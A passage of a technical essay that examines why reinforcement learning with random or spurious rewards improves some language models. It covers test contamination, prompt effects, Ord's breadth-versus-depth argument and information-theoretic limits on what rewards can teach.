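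Chen and colleagues also calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because random pushes mostly cancel over many steps while a steady bias accumulates. If every correction pushed in the same direction, a bias one seventeenth as large as the random pushes would match their total effect after about 300 steps.

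Their explanation is that random rewards do less damage to a model that is already mostly right, because it writes fewer wrong responses that could be rewarded by luck. A Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fits this account. Without clipping, its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable and accuracy collapsed. But Mao and colleagues found that two checkpoints trained on identical responses and rewards gained different amounts, and the quality of the responses cannot explain that difference.

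Qwen's training data may also have included the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* makes this case, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026) summarises the evidence. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Shao and colleagues also tested models on AIME 2025, whose questions appeared after the models' training data ended. They found that rewards other than the correct ones changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes gains in Qwen3-8B to memorised answers and reports that Llama and OLMo-2 stayed at a low level.

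Some of the gain may also reflect a low starting score. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same group, reports that a meaningless prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, without training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that the gains claimed for reinforcement learning should at least exceed what ordinary prompting alone can achieve.

Memorised test questions cannot explain all the gains, because Mao and colleagues also found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They also trained an OLMo-2 checkpoint on random rewards after replacing every question with random tokens. When the prompt still asked the model to solve a maths problem and show its reasoning, the best of 32 runs raised the model's score on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, no evaluation exceeded 23%. The first prompt still indicated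 what kind of behaviour to produce, and some runs happened to strengthen useful forms of it.

### Breadth and depth

In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord suggests that a shortage of bits limits how broadly a model improves, but not how far it improves on the tasks it trains on. This is his best guess at why reinforcement learning succeeds despite delivering up to a million times less information per token than pre-training. He cites DeepMind's game-playing systems, which became superhuman at Go or at particular Atari games but transferred little of what they learned to other games. Pre-training covers thousands of subjects that nobody chose in advance. Ord therefore expects reinforcement learning to produce fewer abilities that surprise a model's developers.

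Several results seem to count against him. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem improved performance in physics, chemistry and biology. A synthetic problem that combined several subjects worked better still. Wang and colleagues tested their mathematics-trained models on ARC, a set of school science questions:

| Training data | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
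|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0% | 30.2% |
| One geometry problem | 55.8% | 33.4% |
| 1,209 mathematics problems | 42.2% | 29.9% |
| 7,500 mathematics problems | 51.6% | 32.8% |

Training on the single geometry problem helped most on both tests, so transfer did not increase with the amount of feedback. The fall on ARC-Easy after training on 1,209 problems does fit Ord's view. So does a result in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, where a version of Qwen3-4B trained by reinforcement learning rose from 49.7% to 91.6% on GSM8K but fell from 21.6% to 5.0% on AMC 2023. However, AMC 2023 has only 40 problems, and answers that were too long or in the wrong format could also explain that fall.

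These tests may not measure the kind of breadth Ord has in mind. A habit such as finishing an answer properly can help in physics as much as in algebra, and a model may need only a bit or two to adopt it. But a thousand unrelated yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be true or false, take 1,000 bits however the model learns them. Rewards can therefore improve scores in many subjects without teaching much about any of them. A direct test would measure new knowledge or skills in subjects far from the training tasks, which neither the science scores nor the mathematics benchmarks do.

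### What a bit count can predict

A count of bits gives firm limits on learning arbitrary facts. If a fact has M equally likely values, the verdicts on K guesses have at most K + 1 possible results, and each result leads the learner to one final answer, so

$$P(\text{final answer is right})\;\le\;\frac{K+1}{M}$$

After a thousand guesses at an eight-digit code, a model has at most about a one in 100,000 chance of having found it. A larger model or a better training rule cannot improve on this, because the model has not received the information it needs to identify the code. This is why rewards failed to teach the random codes that supervised fine-tuning taught easily.

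A similar limit applies to strategies that the policy never tries. If every attempt fails, the rewards are predictable and carry almost no information about what would have worked. When Mao and colleagues trained OLMo-2 checkpoints with correct rewards, one from early in pre-training gained an average of 0.4 points on arithmetic, while one from the end of pre-training gained 79.5. The limit is less strict when a strategy can develop in stages, because rewards for an easier version can make the full strategy more likely. The policy may then learn a strategy that it initially had a one in a hundred trillion chance of trying.

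Bit counts do not predict how much a score will rise. Two of the OLMo checkpoints that Mao and colleagues tested started at 3.5% on arithmetic, a pass rate at which a reward carries at most 0.22 bits. Under the same correct rewards, the best run from one checkpoint reached 8.5% and the best from the other reached 55%. Once a model starts to improve, its rewards carry more information, so part of the difference in bits between the two runs may be a result of the learning rather than its cause.
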